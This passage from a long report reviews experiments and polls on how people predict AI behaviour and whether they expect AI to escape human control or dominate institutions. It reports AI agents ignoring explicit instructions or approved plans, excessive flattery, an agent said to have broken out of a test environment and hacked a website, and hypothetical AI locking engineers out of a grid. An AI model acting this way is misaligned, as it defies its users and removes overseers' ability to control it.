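The other group, which didn't know who was flying, did about as well. The two groups scored 58.6% and 57.5% for the AI, and 65.6% and 66.2% for the human. So the AI's unfamiliar flying style explains the difference better than any prejudice about machines does.

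Students who knew they were watching the AI did no better than a very crude strategy. Sixty percent of the landings succeeded, so their overall accuracy was roughly:

0.6 × 61.6% + 0.4 × 54.2% ≈ 58.6%

For the human pilot, the same sum gives 68.2%. Someone who ignored the recordings and answered "success" every time would have scored 60%. (The students didn't know the success rate, so they couldn't have known that this would work.)

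Afterward, the students estimated how many of their guesses had been right. Their estimates were practically the same for the AI and the human, so they hadn't noticed that their guesses were almost ten points more accurate for the human. On average, their estimates were close to the truth for the AI but too low for the human.

A student sample is enough to show that such a gap can exist. Every student judged both pilots, so differences between students can't explain it. But the experiment can't show how large the gap would be among the public, or whether it would be wider among people who never play games.

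The game is a more serious limitation. The AI learned to fly by trial and error and settled on a strange technique. An AI that flew more like a person might have been just as easy to predict. Chatbots learn from human writing, so their behavior may be more familiar. People who work with a system for months also see the results of its actions, which these students never did.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

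Chatbot users usually judge a system from a few answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would answer a question correctly. They could revise their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 types of task.

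People's estimates didn't change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When people did revise them, they followed fairly regular patterns, and a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one. People reason about each other in much the same way. For example, they assume that someone who can do college physics can also do elementary arithmetic. Language models don't always fit this pattern. Llama-2, a model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic question.

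A better model can do worse in practice if people trust it with questions it can't answer. Suppose a weak model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user gives the weak model 30 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. Impressed by the stronger model, the user gives it 30 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets all the single-variable ones wrong. The stronger model is at least as good as the weak one at every question, but a third of its answers are wrong.

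To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as:

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance of a correct answer, and α is the weight on the model's mistakes. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. A person with a given α would use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

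With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. With the 99% threshold it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so GPT-4's score means that people would have given it, on average, about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. For Alpaca the figure was about 61%.

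That difference is too small to show that better models mislead people more, especially since it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical model of people's beliefs. There is stronger evidence that greater ability had not made the mistakes easier to foresee. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the scores are out of date.

People may find it hard to stop expecting an AI's abilities to go together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants continued to expect this even after seeing evidence against it. Asking the AI to forecast its own performance isn't a reliable solution either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model tested was overconfident.

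### Newer tests of chatbots and agents

Reading a chatbot's explanation of one answer does little to help people predict its next answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, the volunteers also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700.

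Accuracy also depended heavily on the follow-up question. When it only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", volunteers were right more than 80% of the time. When it changed an assumption behind the first question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than a coin toss. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up. But some contained a persuasive, irrelevant detail that led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. With so few volunteers, the small gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in confidence was much larger.

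More capable models may be easier to predict for someone with thousands of recorded answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' probability estimates to predict their decisions. The most capable models acted more consistently on their estimates, so the predictions remained accurate even for new kinds of decision. This consistency is little help to customers who have seen only a few of a model's answers.

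Agents are harder to follow because they take many steps out of sight. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists problems that users have when working with agents, including being unable to tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints of this kind from 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. In 13% of these cases the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved.

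Complaints about agents that failed to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the cases over those 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if other complaints grew faster. Complaints about agents wasting time and money did become more common.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice as well. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. A poll asking whether AI usually behaves as expected would probably also miss many surprises that people didn't notice or recall. The survey is weak evidence about the public, however, because most of these users worked in software engineering or research and only 14 to 17 people rated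 each type of failure.

### Dread and the unknown

A 1970s theory of risk perception offers a reason why unpredictability might frighten people. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. A later review, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, reports that researchers have repeatedly found that the ratings fall into groups, of which the two best known are "dread" and "unknown" risk.

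*Operational Research* (2023) defines dread risks as those that people feel unable to control and that could kill many at once, among other traits. It defines unknown risks as those that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics, which helps explain why it often feels more dangerous than driving, even though cars kill far more people.

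Advanced AI seems to fit both descriptions. It is new, even its developers don't fully understand it, and people can imagine it causing a catastrophe that they could do nothing to prevent. In the Wisconsin survey, more respondents saw AI in general as very or extremely risky for society (48.6%) than said the same of generative AI (40.3%). The researchers had described AI with examples that included self-driving cars and military programs, and generative AI as a tool for making text, images or music. Given those descriptions, the theory predicts more worry about AI in general. The result therefore gives the theory some support, but doesn't show whether dread or unfamiliarity was responsible.

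Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity matters less. Americans, even the young, haven't grown calmer as they got used to chatbots, though they should have if unfamiliarity were the main cause of fear.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested the theory on 1,004 risks, including AI. The traditional ratings explained about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought things were, and a single dimension resembling dread accounted for most of that. "Unknown" wasn't a clearly separate dimension, because ratings of how new or unknown a risk was were tied at least as closely to the dread dimension. These results describe risks in general, and AI could be an exception.

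Dread doesn't explain everything either. In three online experiments with over 10,000 Americans and Britons, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found more concern about immediate harms from AI, such as job losses and discrimination, than about human extinction. On the simplest reading of the theory, extinction should worry people most. DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, reports that concern about immediate harms remained high even after participants read dramatic warnings about AI threatening humanity.

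People may greatly dread an outcome that they consider relatively improbable, and *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war. The theory is therefore better at explaining why an AI catastrophe is frightening to imagine than at predicting which of AI's effects people will say worry them most.

### Fearing unpredictability and overrating one's foresight

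A person can fear that AI is unpredictable and still overrate their ability to predict it. For example, someone might expect AI to affect the country in ways nobody can foresee, yet not check the totals a chatbot gives them because they believe they would notice a mistake. A poll can measure the fear, but to measure the overconfidence, researchers have to compare people's predictions with what the AI does.

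There is much less evidence for overconfidence than for fear, and not everyone is overconfident. In Kandul and colleagues' experiment, the students who overestimated how well they could predict were those who played the game well. Students whose own landing rate was ten percentage points higher believed that about two percentage points more of their guesses were right, but their guesses were no more accurate. If the same happens at work, the experts employers choose to supervise an AI may be especially likely to think they can tell when it is about to fail.

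Hong and Roth's volunteers became more confident for a different reason: they had read an explanation. Training supervisors and making AI explain itself are common proposals for keeping it under human control. Both could make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much better, so employers who rely on either should check whether supervisors catch more of the AI's mistakes.

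## Whether people expect to lose control of AI

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI. This is different from supervisors overlooking an AI's mistakes, because their employer can usually still switch the system off. Pollsters ask whether people worry about loss of control, how likely they think it is, and whether they think preventing it is important. The figures range from a quarter of American adults who think loss of control is very likely to 86% of likely voters who want the most powerful AI to have an off switch.

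### What people might lose control of

Few poll questions describe loss of control so strictly. The Reuters/Ipsos question of August 2025, for example, was about uncontrollable "consequences", which could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026 asked about another kind of loss, in which people can no longer make their own decisions without AI. This could happen even with perfectly obedient AI, because the cause would be people relying on it too much. ABC News reported that 62% of all adults saw a high risk of this. The figure was 67% among adults under 50, 68% among Democrats and 55% among Republicans.

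How long the loss of control lasts also matters. If a company's AI agent gets around its restrictions on a Friday and engineers shut it down on Monday, the company has lost control of one system for a weekend, which is different from humanity losing control of AI. Poll questions seldom distinguish between the two, so a respondent thinking of a runaway agent can give the same answer as one thinking of a permanent takeover.

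### How likely people think it is

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked the most direct question about likelihood. In late October 2025, it asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 26% | 10% |
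| It will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| It will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| It will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 32% | 14% |

A majority of respondents thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, but more of them said "somewhat likely" than "very likely". 65% chose one of the two middle answers, "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", which suggests that most Americans had no firm view. Only 10% ruled the prediction out.

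The question set no deadline, so someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 would both answer "likely". It also had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side. The pollsters did include that option elsewhere in the survey, when they asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, and 13% said they were not sure.

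The strangest result appears when two of the predictions are set side by side. While 63% thought it likely that humans would be unable to control AI, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The same people answered both questions, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have called both predictions likely:

61 + 63 − 100 = 24

At least 24% of people called both predictions likely. The true share is probably higher, because it would be 24% only if nobody called both unlikely. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, the share would be 0.61 × 0.63, or about 38%. It could be at most 61%.

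### Can AI escape control without outsmarting people?

Some of these respondents may have been confused. The prediction that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence" contains two claims, and a person who felt sure of the first may have answered "likely" without thinking much about the second. The lack of a "not sure" option could also explain much of the overlap. If the 13% who were unsure about AI's effect on humanity had all answered "somewhat likely" to both predictions, they would make up about half of the 24%.

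Another possibility is that people tend to answer "likely" whatever the prediction, much as they tend to answer "agree" whatever the statement. All five predictions won majorities, although they describe very different futures, and the average respondent called three of the five likely. YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern in a poll for *The Economist* around the end of May 2026. It gave Americans five statements about AI, some favorable and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them.

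The Yahoo/YouGov survey contains a sign of this habit. Although 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, only 47% said its effect on humanity would be mostly negative. So at least 6% of respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative. They probably answered "somewhat likely" without much conviction, though a few may have expected AI to bring centuries of benefits first.

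Acquiescence probably doesn't explain the whole overlap. It accounted for 5 to 15 points in the experiments by Cruz and colleagues. Subtracting that from the Yahoo/YouGov total of 124% would still leave between 9% and 19% of respondents who thought both predictions likely. This correction is rough because people may be more or less inclined to choose "likely" than "agree".

The remaining respondents may have held a coherent view. People lose control of things less intelligent than they are, such as computer viruses and invasive species. Those examples don't quite fit the Yahoo/YouGov wording, which attributes the loss of control to AI becoming "so intellectually advanced", but an AI could be that advanced without surpassing humans. An AI only as clever as a capable person could still be hard to stop if it worked much faster or ran as thousands of copies. This view is compatible with the most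 popular of the five predictions, that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can, which requires AI only to match people.

People may also disagree about what intelligence includes. In YouGov's poll, 83% agreed with a statement from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV that AI is unable to know what things like love, work and friendship are. Anyone who counts such knowledge as part of intelligence could believe that AI will never surpass people and still expect it to outwit them. The same poll asked about the narrower idea of "reasoning and thinking", and 21% of adults under 45 said that AI was already better at it than humans, compared with 14% of older adults.

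Each of the three explanations probably applies to some people, but the published totals don't show how many. A pollster could find out by asking everyone who gave both answers to explain them. Until then, the 25% who called loss of control "very likely" are a better guide than the 63% to how many Americans firmly expected it. It is also possible that nobody called both predictions "very likely", since 25% and 22% add up to far less than 100%.

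### Worry about AI and worry about people

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults that CBS News and YouGov conducted in September 2026. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI models to harm others.

The second worry is misuse, in which a human remains in control and causes the harm. More Americans may worry about misuse because they have already encountered it in scams and faked videos, whereas few have seen an AI do serious damage on its own initiative. A majority holds each worry, so some people must hold both. The two worries can still lead to opposite remedies, because an AI that always obeyed its user would never act on its own but would also help a criminal.

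An AI can also act on its own without escaping control. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian, for example, has harmed someone without being told to, but its operator can stop it within seconds. The CBS item therefore probably counts some people who worry about accidents but are not thinking of a system that nobody can switch off.

CBS also published a video report by Salvanto, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*. Its title implies that most Americans expect harm, but the article describes a worry.

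The share of people who are worried also doesn't show how worried they are. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) found that 69% of Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans, including 28% who were only "somewhat" concerned. The next option down was "not at all concerned", so people who were slightly worried had no milder answer to give.

Worry about AI acting on its own may partly reflect a general pessimism about the technology. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too, while age and party made little difference. One example is Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota interviewed by the Associated Press for a story in the Los Angeles Times. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which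 robots kill people, but said of AI's future, "I don't know where it's going to land."

### Why nearly everyone wants an off switch

Questions about importance produce the highest figures. In the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Los Angeles Times reports that about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. Only about half said so about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

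Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could have called every goal important, but many did not. The gap of about 30 points between human control and innovation therefore shows what people want the government to put first. It doesn't show how likely they think humans are to lose control, just as a high rating for protecting workers doesn't show how many jobs they expect to disappear.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, got slightly higher figures when it put three statements to 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

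| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and Congress should make sure of a response | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

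Agreement was similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, ranging from 79% to 88%. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably adds a few points to each figure, but so few people disagreed that it can't have created the majorities. The order of the questions may also have raised agreement, since respondents had just answered six questions about government oversight of AI, two of which mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

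American voters almost certainly do want an off switch, but these figures don't show that they expect to need one. The switch in the question is free and has no drawbacks, so even a slight risk is reason enough to want it. Ruth, the bookkeeper who gives an AI takeover one chance in fifty, would want one, and so would someone who thought the chance was one in a million. Someone convinced that AI will escape control might even answer "disagree," because they think a superhuman system would find a way around the switch.

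The statement about Congress is also ambiguous because it combines a claim about risk with a demand for action, and a voter who likes the demand may agree without having considered the claim. Even voters who accept the claim may not expect the harm to happen, since a "serious" risk can be a small chance of something terrible, such as a reactor accident.

The same poll provides a direct check. AIPI also asked whether respondents were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, and 56% leaned toward concern. The other 43% or so were excited, neutral or unsure. Since 86% wanted an off switch, the two groups must overlap:

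86 + 43 − 100 = 29

So at least 29% of likely voters wanted an off switch without being more concerned than excited about AI. By the same calculation, at least 27% were not more concerned than excited but still agreed with the statement about a serious risk of losing control. People can therefore agree with either statement and still be fairly relaxed about AI.

Agreement also doesn't show what people would give up for control. Although 82% said companies should hold off on AI smarter than humans until they could control it, when the choice was between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and mandatory safety measures, only 21% favored the ban and 66% preferred the safety measures. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But they suggest that many people who agreed with the statement supported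 the principle that companies should control what they build, without particularly wanting them to stop building.

### Did opinion change after the incidents of 2026?

Loss of control was often in the news in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in July that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI community, and that in September it canceled the release of a new model over safety concerns. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump opposed slowing down.

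Researchers need to ask the same question before and after these events to tell whether they changed people's minds. Each control question described above has only one result, and comparing results from different questions can't show a change in opinion. In June, 84% of likely voters agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI. In September, about 80% of adults called human control highly important. Putting the two figures on one chart would make it look as if Americans grew calmer after an AI broke out of its test environment, even though the two polls asked different questions of different groups.

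The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked broader questions about AI in two surveys in 2026 and found no clear change in the impact people expected AI to have. The second survey ended on July 19, before most of the news, so it is more useful as a baseline. Among people who took part both times, the share who thought the government had regulated AI too little rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance. Opinion seems to have been fairly steady before the autumn, so if Annenberg surveyed these people again and found a large shift, the events would be a plausible cause.

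Another repeated survey, the National AI Opinion Monitor, did find a change in feeling. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes three rounds of the survey, the latest with 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Anger about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, while confidence in AI stayed at 46%. The rise is large, but it covers more than a year and a half in which people also read about layoffs and data centers. The survey also used an opt-in sample, and some respondents answered before most of the summer's news. Above all, people can be angry about AI without believing that anyone will lose control of it.

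One comparison extends past the September announcements. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew's February survey, but many people in Pew's survey said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share was about 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's. This ten-point drop probably comes from undecided people choosing "about right" when they had to choose something. The same difference in format could just as easily hide a real rise in the share who think AI is moving too fast.

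There is therefore no good evidence on whether the incidents made Americans more likely to expect a loss of control. The simplest test would be for Yahoo and YouGov to repeat their 2025 question word for word. If the new sample were the same size, about 68% of respondents would have to call loss of control likely, up from 63%, before we could be confident that opinion had changed.

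## Whether people expect AI to dominate human institutions

Dominance means AI holding power over people or institutions such as governments, courts, companies and the media. It differs from loss of control. A computer virus that nobody can delete is out of control, but it does not govern people or institutions. An AI judge has power over everyone who appears in its court, but it remains under human control as long as parliament can dismiss it.

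### Four forms of dominance

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | AI takes power that nobody gave it | An AI locks engineers out of the electricity grid and makes demands |
| Formal office | People give AI a post with authority | A new law lets an AI judge small claims |
| Steering | AI shapes what people know and do without holding a post | A news feed determines which stories voters see |
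| Rule by an elite | A few people use AI to rule everyone else | A president uses AI to track every critic |

An elite could use AI to rule even if the AI had no goals of its own and always obeyed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can shift power among people "without acting independently", because surveillance, prediction and persuasion strengthen whoever controls the system.

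These forms overlap. Suppose a city appoints an AI to run its water supply for a year, then keeps renewing the appointment until no engineer is left who could do the job. The AI holds an office the city gave it, but the city is as unable to take back control as it would be if the AI had seized the pumps.

When a human only signs the papers, it is hard to distinguish an AI that holds an office from one that steers the officeholder. Ruth, the bookkeeper, applies for a loan. An AI recommends refusing her, and a bank employee signs the letter, as he has signed every refusal the AI recommended this year. Formally, the employee decides and the AI only steers him, but Ruth would get the same letter if the bank had given the AI the final say.

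In an American survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), respondents rated eight possible effects of AI and were most worried about the use of realistic fake photos and audio to manipulate an election. Almost 40% were extremely concerned. Such fakes could involve an elite ruling by means of AI, if a party orders them to win power, or AI steering voters in a direction that nobody chose, if a news feed spreads them because they attract clicks.

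A coup could combine a seizure of power with rule by an elite. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them. The plotters would then depend on AI to do the work of soldiers and officials, and would rule only as long as they could switch it off.

### An early British survey

The idea of machines ruling people was familiar well before ChatGPT. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported an online survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents who had heard of AI saw eight statements about what it might do, based on four hopes and four matching fears.

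| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI improves medicine so much that we could live forever | Inhumanity: AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | Obsolescence: we rely on machines too much, and they replace people |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | Alienation: we prefer AI's company to that of humans |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us |

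In the survey, "dominance" refers to a country's military strength, so the closest match to AI dominating people is "uprising". Of those asked, 44% had heard of that idea, making it the third most familiar of the eight, after obsolescence (55%) and ease (53%).

Respondents then rated each statement from 1 to 10. For uprising, 45% chose one of the three scores for most concern, and 7% chose one of the three for most excitement. On likelihood, 30% chose one of the three highest scores and 16% one of the three lowest, leaving more than half in the middle. The paper says that most respondents thought uprising likely, but its figures show only that more people thought it likely than unlikely. Just over a fifth expected uprising to affect them personally in their lifetime.

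Respondents thought stronger armies were more likely than an uprising, with 42% rating stronger armies likely and 7% unlikely, but fewer were concerned about them (34%). These Britons were therefore more inclined to expect AI to add to human power than to exceed it, but more worried that it would exceed it. However, the uprising statement was vague, because computers becoming "more powerful than us" could mean that they are better at calculating or that they are in charge of the government.

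About 62% also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When the researchers asked why, some said that companies would go ahead whatever ordinary people thought, and others said that the government or scientists had power over AI.

### Concern about AI dominating humans

In a 2025 Verasight survey of 1,509 American adults, 69% were concerned about "AI dominating humans." That figure combines the first three answers below.

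| How concerned about AI dominating humans | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely concerned | 21% |
| Very concerned | 20% |
| Somewhat concerned | 28% |
| Not at all concerned | 25% |
| Unfamiliar with this topic | 5% |

Only 41% of respondents were more than somewhat concerned about domination by AI. The question didn't explain what domination would involve, so one respondent may have pictured robot soldiers and another a manager who always follows software's recommendations.

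A similar question produced a higher figure in early 2026. According to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Nobody is recorded as "somewhat" concerned, so mildly worried voters seem to have had to move up or down the scale. If 40% of Verasight's "somewhat" group had moved up, its figure would also have been 52%:

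41 + 0.4 × 28 ≈ 52

The two polls are therefore weak evidence that worry grew between them, especially since Fox interviewed only voters.

Fox found more concern about machines taking control among Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%) than among voters as a whole. On most questions about AI in 2026, however, Democrats were more negative than Republicans, so this concern may be partly separate from dislike of AI or of the companies that make it.

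In the same poll, 80% were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media, compared with 52% who were as concerned about AI taking control. This suggests that Americans worry more about AI influencing people than about it taking control. A German study asked how likely people thought such outcomes were.

### What Germans expect within ten years

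*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 AI researchers, most of them in Germany. The public sample came from a survey panel, with quotas meant to match the population on traits such as age, gender and region. The team found the AI researchers through its own contacts and published email addresses.

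Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71 describing what AI might do in ten years. For each, they chose one of six points from "will not happen" to "will happen". They also rated how risky, how useful and how good or bad the outcome would be. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100 and averaged them.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Form | Public | AI researchers |
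|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our behavior in public | Steering | +55 | +71 |
| controls what messages we receive | Steering | +52 | +65 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | Office or steering | +36 | +68 |
| is influenced by an elite | Rule by an elite | +28 | +52 |
| decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations | Office or steering | +25 | +55 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | Loss of control | +18 | −24 |
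| runs companies | Office | −7 | −25 |
| makes political decisions | Office | −17 | +4 |
| administers justice in legal matters | Office | −29 | −6 |
| *Average of all 71 statements* | | +13 | +25 |

The German public expected AI to have informal influence much more than it expected AI to rule formally. The average rating was 72 points higher for AI supervising public behavior than for AI making political decisions.

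The public rated AI supervision of private life as far more likely than AI making political decisions (+56 compared with −17). They considered the two about equally bad (−51 and −50 on the scale from bad to good), so wishful thinking doesn't explain the difference in likelihood ratings.

A better explanation is that giving AI formal power requires more people's permission. Parliament would have to change the law before an AI could sit as a judge, and politicians would have to vote to hand over their own work, whereas a company can change its news feed without asking anyone. Many people have also already seen cameras in stations and feeds that choose what they read, so some of the high ratings may reflect the present more than the future.

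Doubts about AI's ability could also affect these expectations. YouGov (2026) asked Americans how AI would compare with professionals at various jobs in ten years. For judging court cases, 52% expected AI to be worse and 13% better. The figures were 44% and 17% for writing legislation, and 44% and 14% for running a business. Of the three, Americans doubted AI most at judging, which was also the least expected in Germany. These answers don't show whether Americans expect AI to get the jobs, because an employer can choose a worse candidate who costs less.

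The contrast between AI having influence and AI holding office has exceptions. Germans thought it fairly likely that AI would decide on loans and hiring, and they gave "determines warfare" a score of +24. They seem to have expected AI to make many decisions that seriously affect individuals, while humans remained judges, politicians and chief executives. If these people mostly approve what AI recommends, as Ruth's bank does, they could lose much of their power while keeping their titles.

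### Why −17 doesn't mean 17% of people

A score of −17 is the average of people's answers, each counted as −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 or +100. Very different opinions can produce the same average. The score doesn't mean that 17% of people rejected the idea, or that 17% more rejected it than accepted it.

Let *p* be the share of people whose answer fell on the "will happen" side. This share is as small as possible if all of those people were certain (+100) and everyone else was only slightly doubtful (−20):

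100*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = −17, so *p* = 2.5%

It is as large as possible if they leaned only slightly toward "will happen" (+20) and everyone else was certain it wouldn't (−100):

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = −17, so *p* ≈ 69%

Neither extreme is realistic, but we can't tell from the average alone whether a majority expected AI to make political decisions. By the first calculation, though, an average as high as +52 requires at least 60% of people to have leaned toward "will happen". So a majority of the German sample expected AI to control the messages people receive, and a majority also expected it to supervise their behavior in public.

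The scale had no middle answer, so a score near zero, such as −7 for running companies, could mean that respondents were truly divided or that many of them were guessing.

### Where the public and AI researchers disagree

The public thought it more likely than the researchers did that humans would lose control of AI (+18 compared with −24), but less likely that AI would make political decisions (−17 compared with +4). The evidence for the first difference is much stronger.

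Because each person rated only 15 statements, an average statement received about 230 ratings from the public but only 25 from researchers. Given how widely ratings varied across the whole study, the margin of error for one statement is roughly 9 points for the public and 26 for researchers. A gap between the groups would have to be about 25 to 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 42-point gap on control is larger than that, but the 21-point gap on political decisions is not.

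On average, the researchers also rated statements about 12 points more likely, which accounts for more than half of the gap on political decisions. On control, they gave a lower likelihood despite this tendency, which makes that disagreement more striking.

The researchers may know more about how AI systems work and how to stop them. They may also be reluctant to believe that their field is creating something uncontrollable. The ratings don't show how much each explanation matters. They also date from before the incidents of 2026, which could have changed minds in either group. The public answered in German and the researchers in English, so small differences in wording may also have affected the ratings.

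Perhaps surprisingly, the public thought loss of control was more likely than AI running companies, making political decisions or administering justice. These views are compatible if people think humans could lose control while still holding all the official posts. Respondents may also have been thinking of fairly ordinary failures, such as software that nobody in a company fully understands. In a Swedish study, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents thought a more extreme outcome, superintelligent AI that humans can't control, was more than 20 years away.

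### Power for the people behind AI

Americans are very suspicious of AI companies' motives. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether these companies and their developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four reasons.

| Are AI companies encouraging AI's use to… | Yes |
|---|---|
| give themselves more power | 78% |
| replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
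| make tasks easier for people to do | 68% |

These figures imply that at least 49% of Americans believe the companies want both power and scientific progress. Most Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) answered yes about power. Adults under 30 were a little less likely to do so than older adults, at 71%, although they are more negative about AI in many other polls.

The question measures beliefs about companies' motives, and companies that seek power can still be stopped by competitors, courts or governments. "Power" might also mean a bigger share of the market, which falls far short of ruling a country. However, most respondents had little faith in government as a restraint. In the same poll, 67% said that US government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

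Distrust of technology companies has grown since 2019, when 35% of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government and 58% said the opposite. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that by June 2026, 52% chose Big Tech and 47% big government. One of Fox's pollsters linked the change to AI, but the question doesn't mention AI, and people also have older complaints about these companies, such as how they handle personal data.

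*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and then judged possible reasons not to develop it. Almost equal shares called each one a good reason: 66% for AI becoming impossible to control, 65% for power concentrating in whoever creates it and 65% for AI replacing human decision-making. People who object to superhuman AI can accept every reason on the list, so this format can't show which of these forms of dominance they think most likely.

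Some experts also worry about concentrated power. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 international experts to pick the three AI risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Power centralization ranked second of 24 risks, chosen by 23.5% of experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

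### Decisions that people stop making for themselves
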